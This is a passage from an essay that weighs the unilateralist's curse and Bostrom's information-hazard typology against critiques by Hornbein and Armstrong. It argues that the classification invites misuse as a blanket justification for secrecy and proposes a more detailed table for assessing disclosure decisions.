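Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle, because mavericks and dissidents began many changes that most people now regard as progress. If Daniel Ellsberg had imagined a vote among the officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, he would probably have kept them secret. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful dissent may be easier to remember than failed dissent, and that a vote could include outsiders who would have wanted to read the papers.

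Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, argues that people already have strong reasons to conform, such as loyalty to friends and the fear of losing funding. Hornbein thinks a general principle of conformity would add to this pressure and slow progress, so people who want to stop a project should identify a specific harm. Hornbein makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but thinks well-meaning individuals are at most a minor factor in them. This claim about individuals is doubtful, because Joliot's group in Paris had no wish to help Germany build a bomb, yet its paper helped start an official German research program.

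Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, offers a better way to limit the principle. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects. Later trials will look for them, so one optimistic person can't do much damage. The curse matters most where no such checks exist, which Armstrong thinks is most likely with rare catastrophes, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. On this view, a biologist with a method for making a virus more contagious should consult others before publishing, while someone with an unusual theory of history should publish it without doing so.

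### The typology and its users

The charge that the typology justifies too much secrecy is partly right about Bostrom's classification but mostly wrong about his argument. A general rule of silence would ignore much of what he wrote. He says that doing nothing is often the best response, warns about special interests and leaves the choice of policy open. The 2016 paper he wrote with Douglas and Sandberg also applies its reasoning to vetoes.

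Convergence Analysis noted in 2020 that many people had not read Bostrom's 34-page paper and that some misused his term. Someone who ends a conversation by saying "info hazard", without naming a harm or letting anyone else check, is responsible for that choice, and so are the senior people who reward it. Secret organizations behaved in similar ways long before the paper was published in 2011, so the behavior doesn't depend on the typology.

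The classification still makes this misuse easier. It puts trivial and catastrophic risks under one alarming name, doesn't show how common they are, and leaves out the harms of withholding information. The warnings that would correct this impression come in the last few pages, and others can copy the table without them, as LessWrong's entry does. A more useful table would have columns for who could be harmed, what an attacker still lacks, who would benefit from publication, and what harm secrecy would do. Filling these in would take more work than naming a type, but someone who couldn't do it, even privately for a trusted reviewer, would have little reason to expect others to stay silent.
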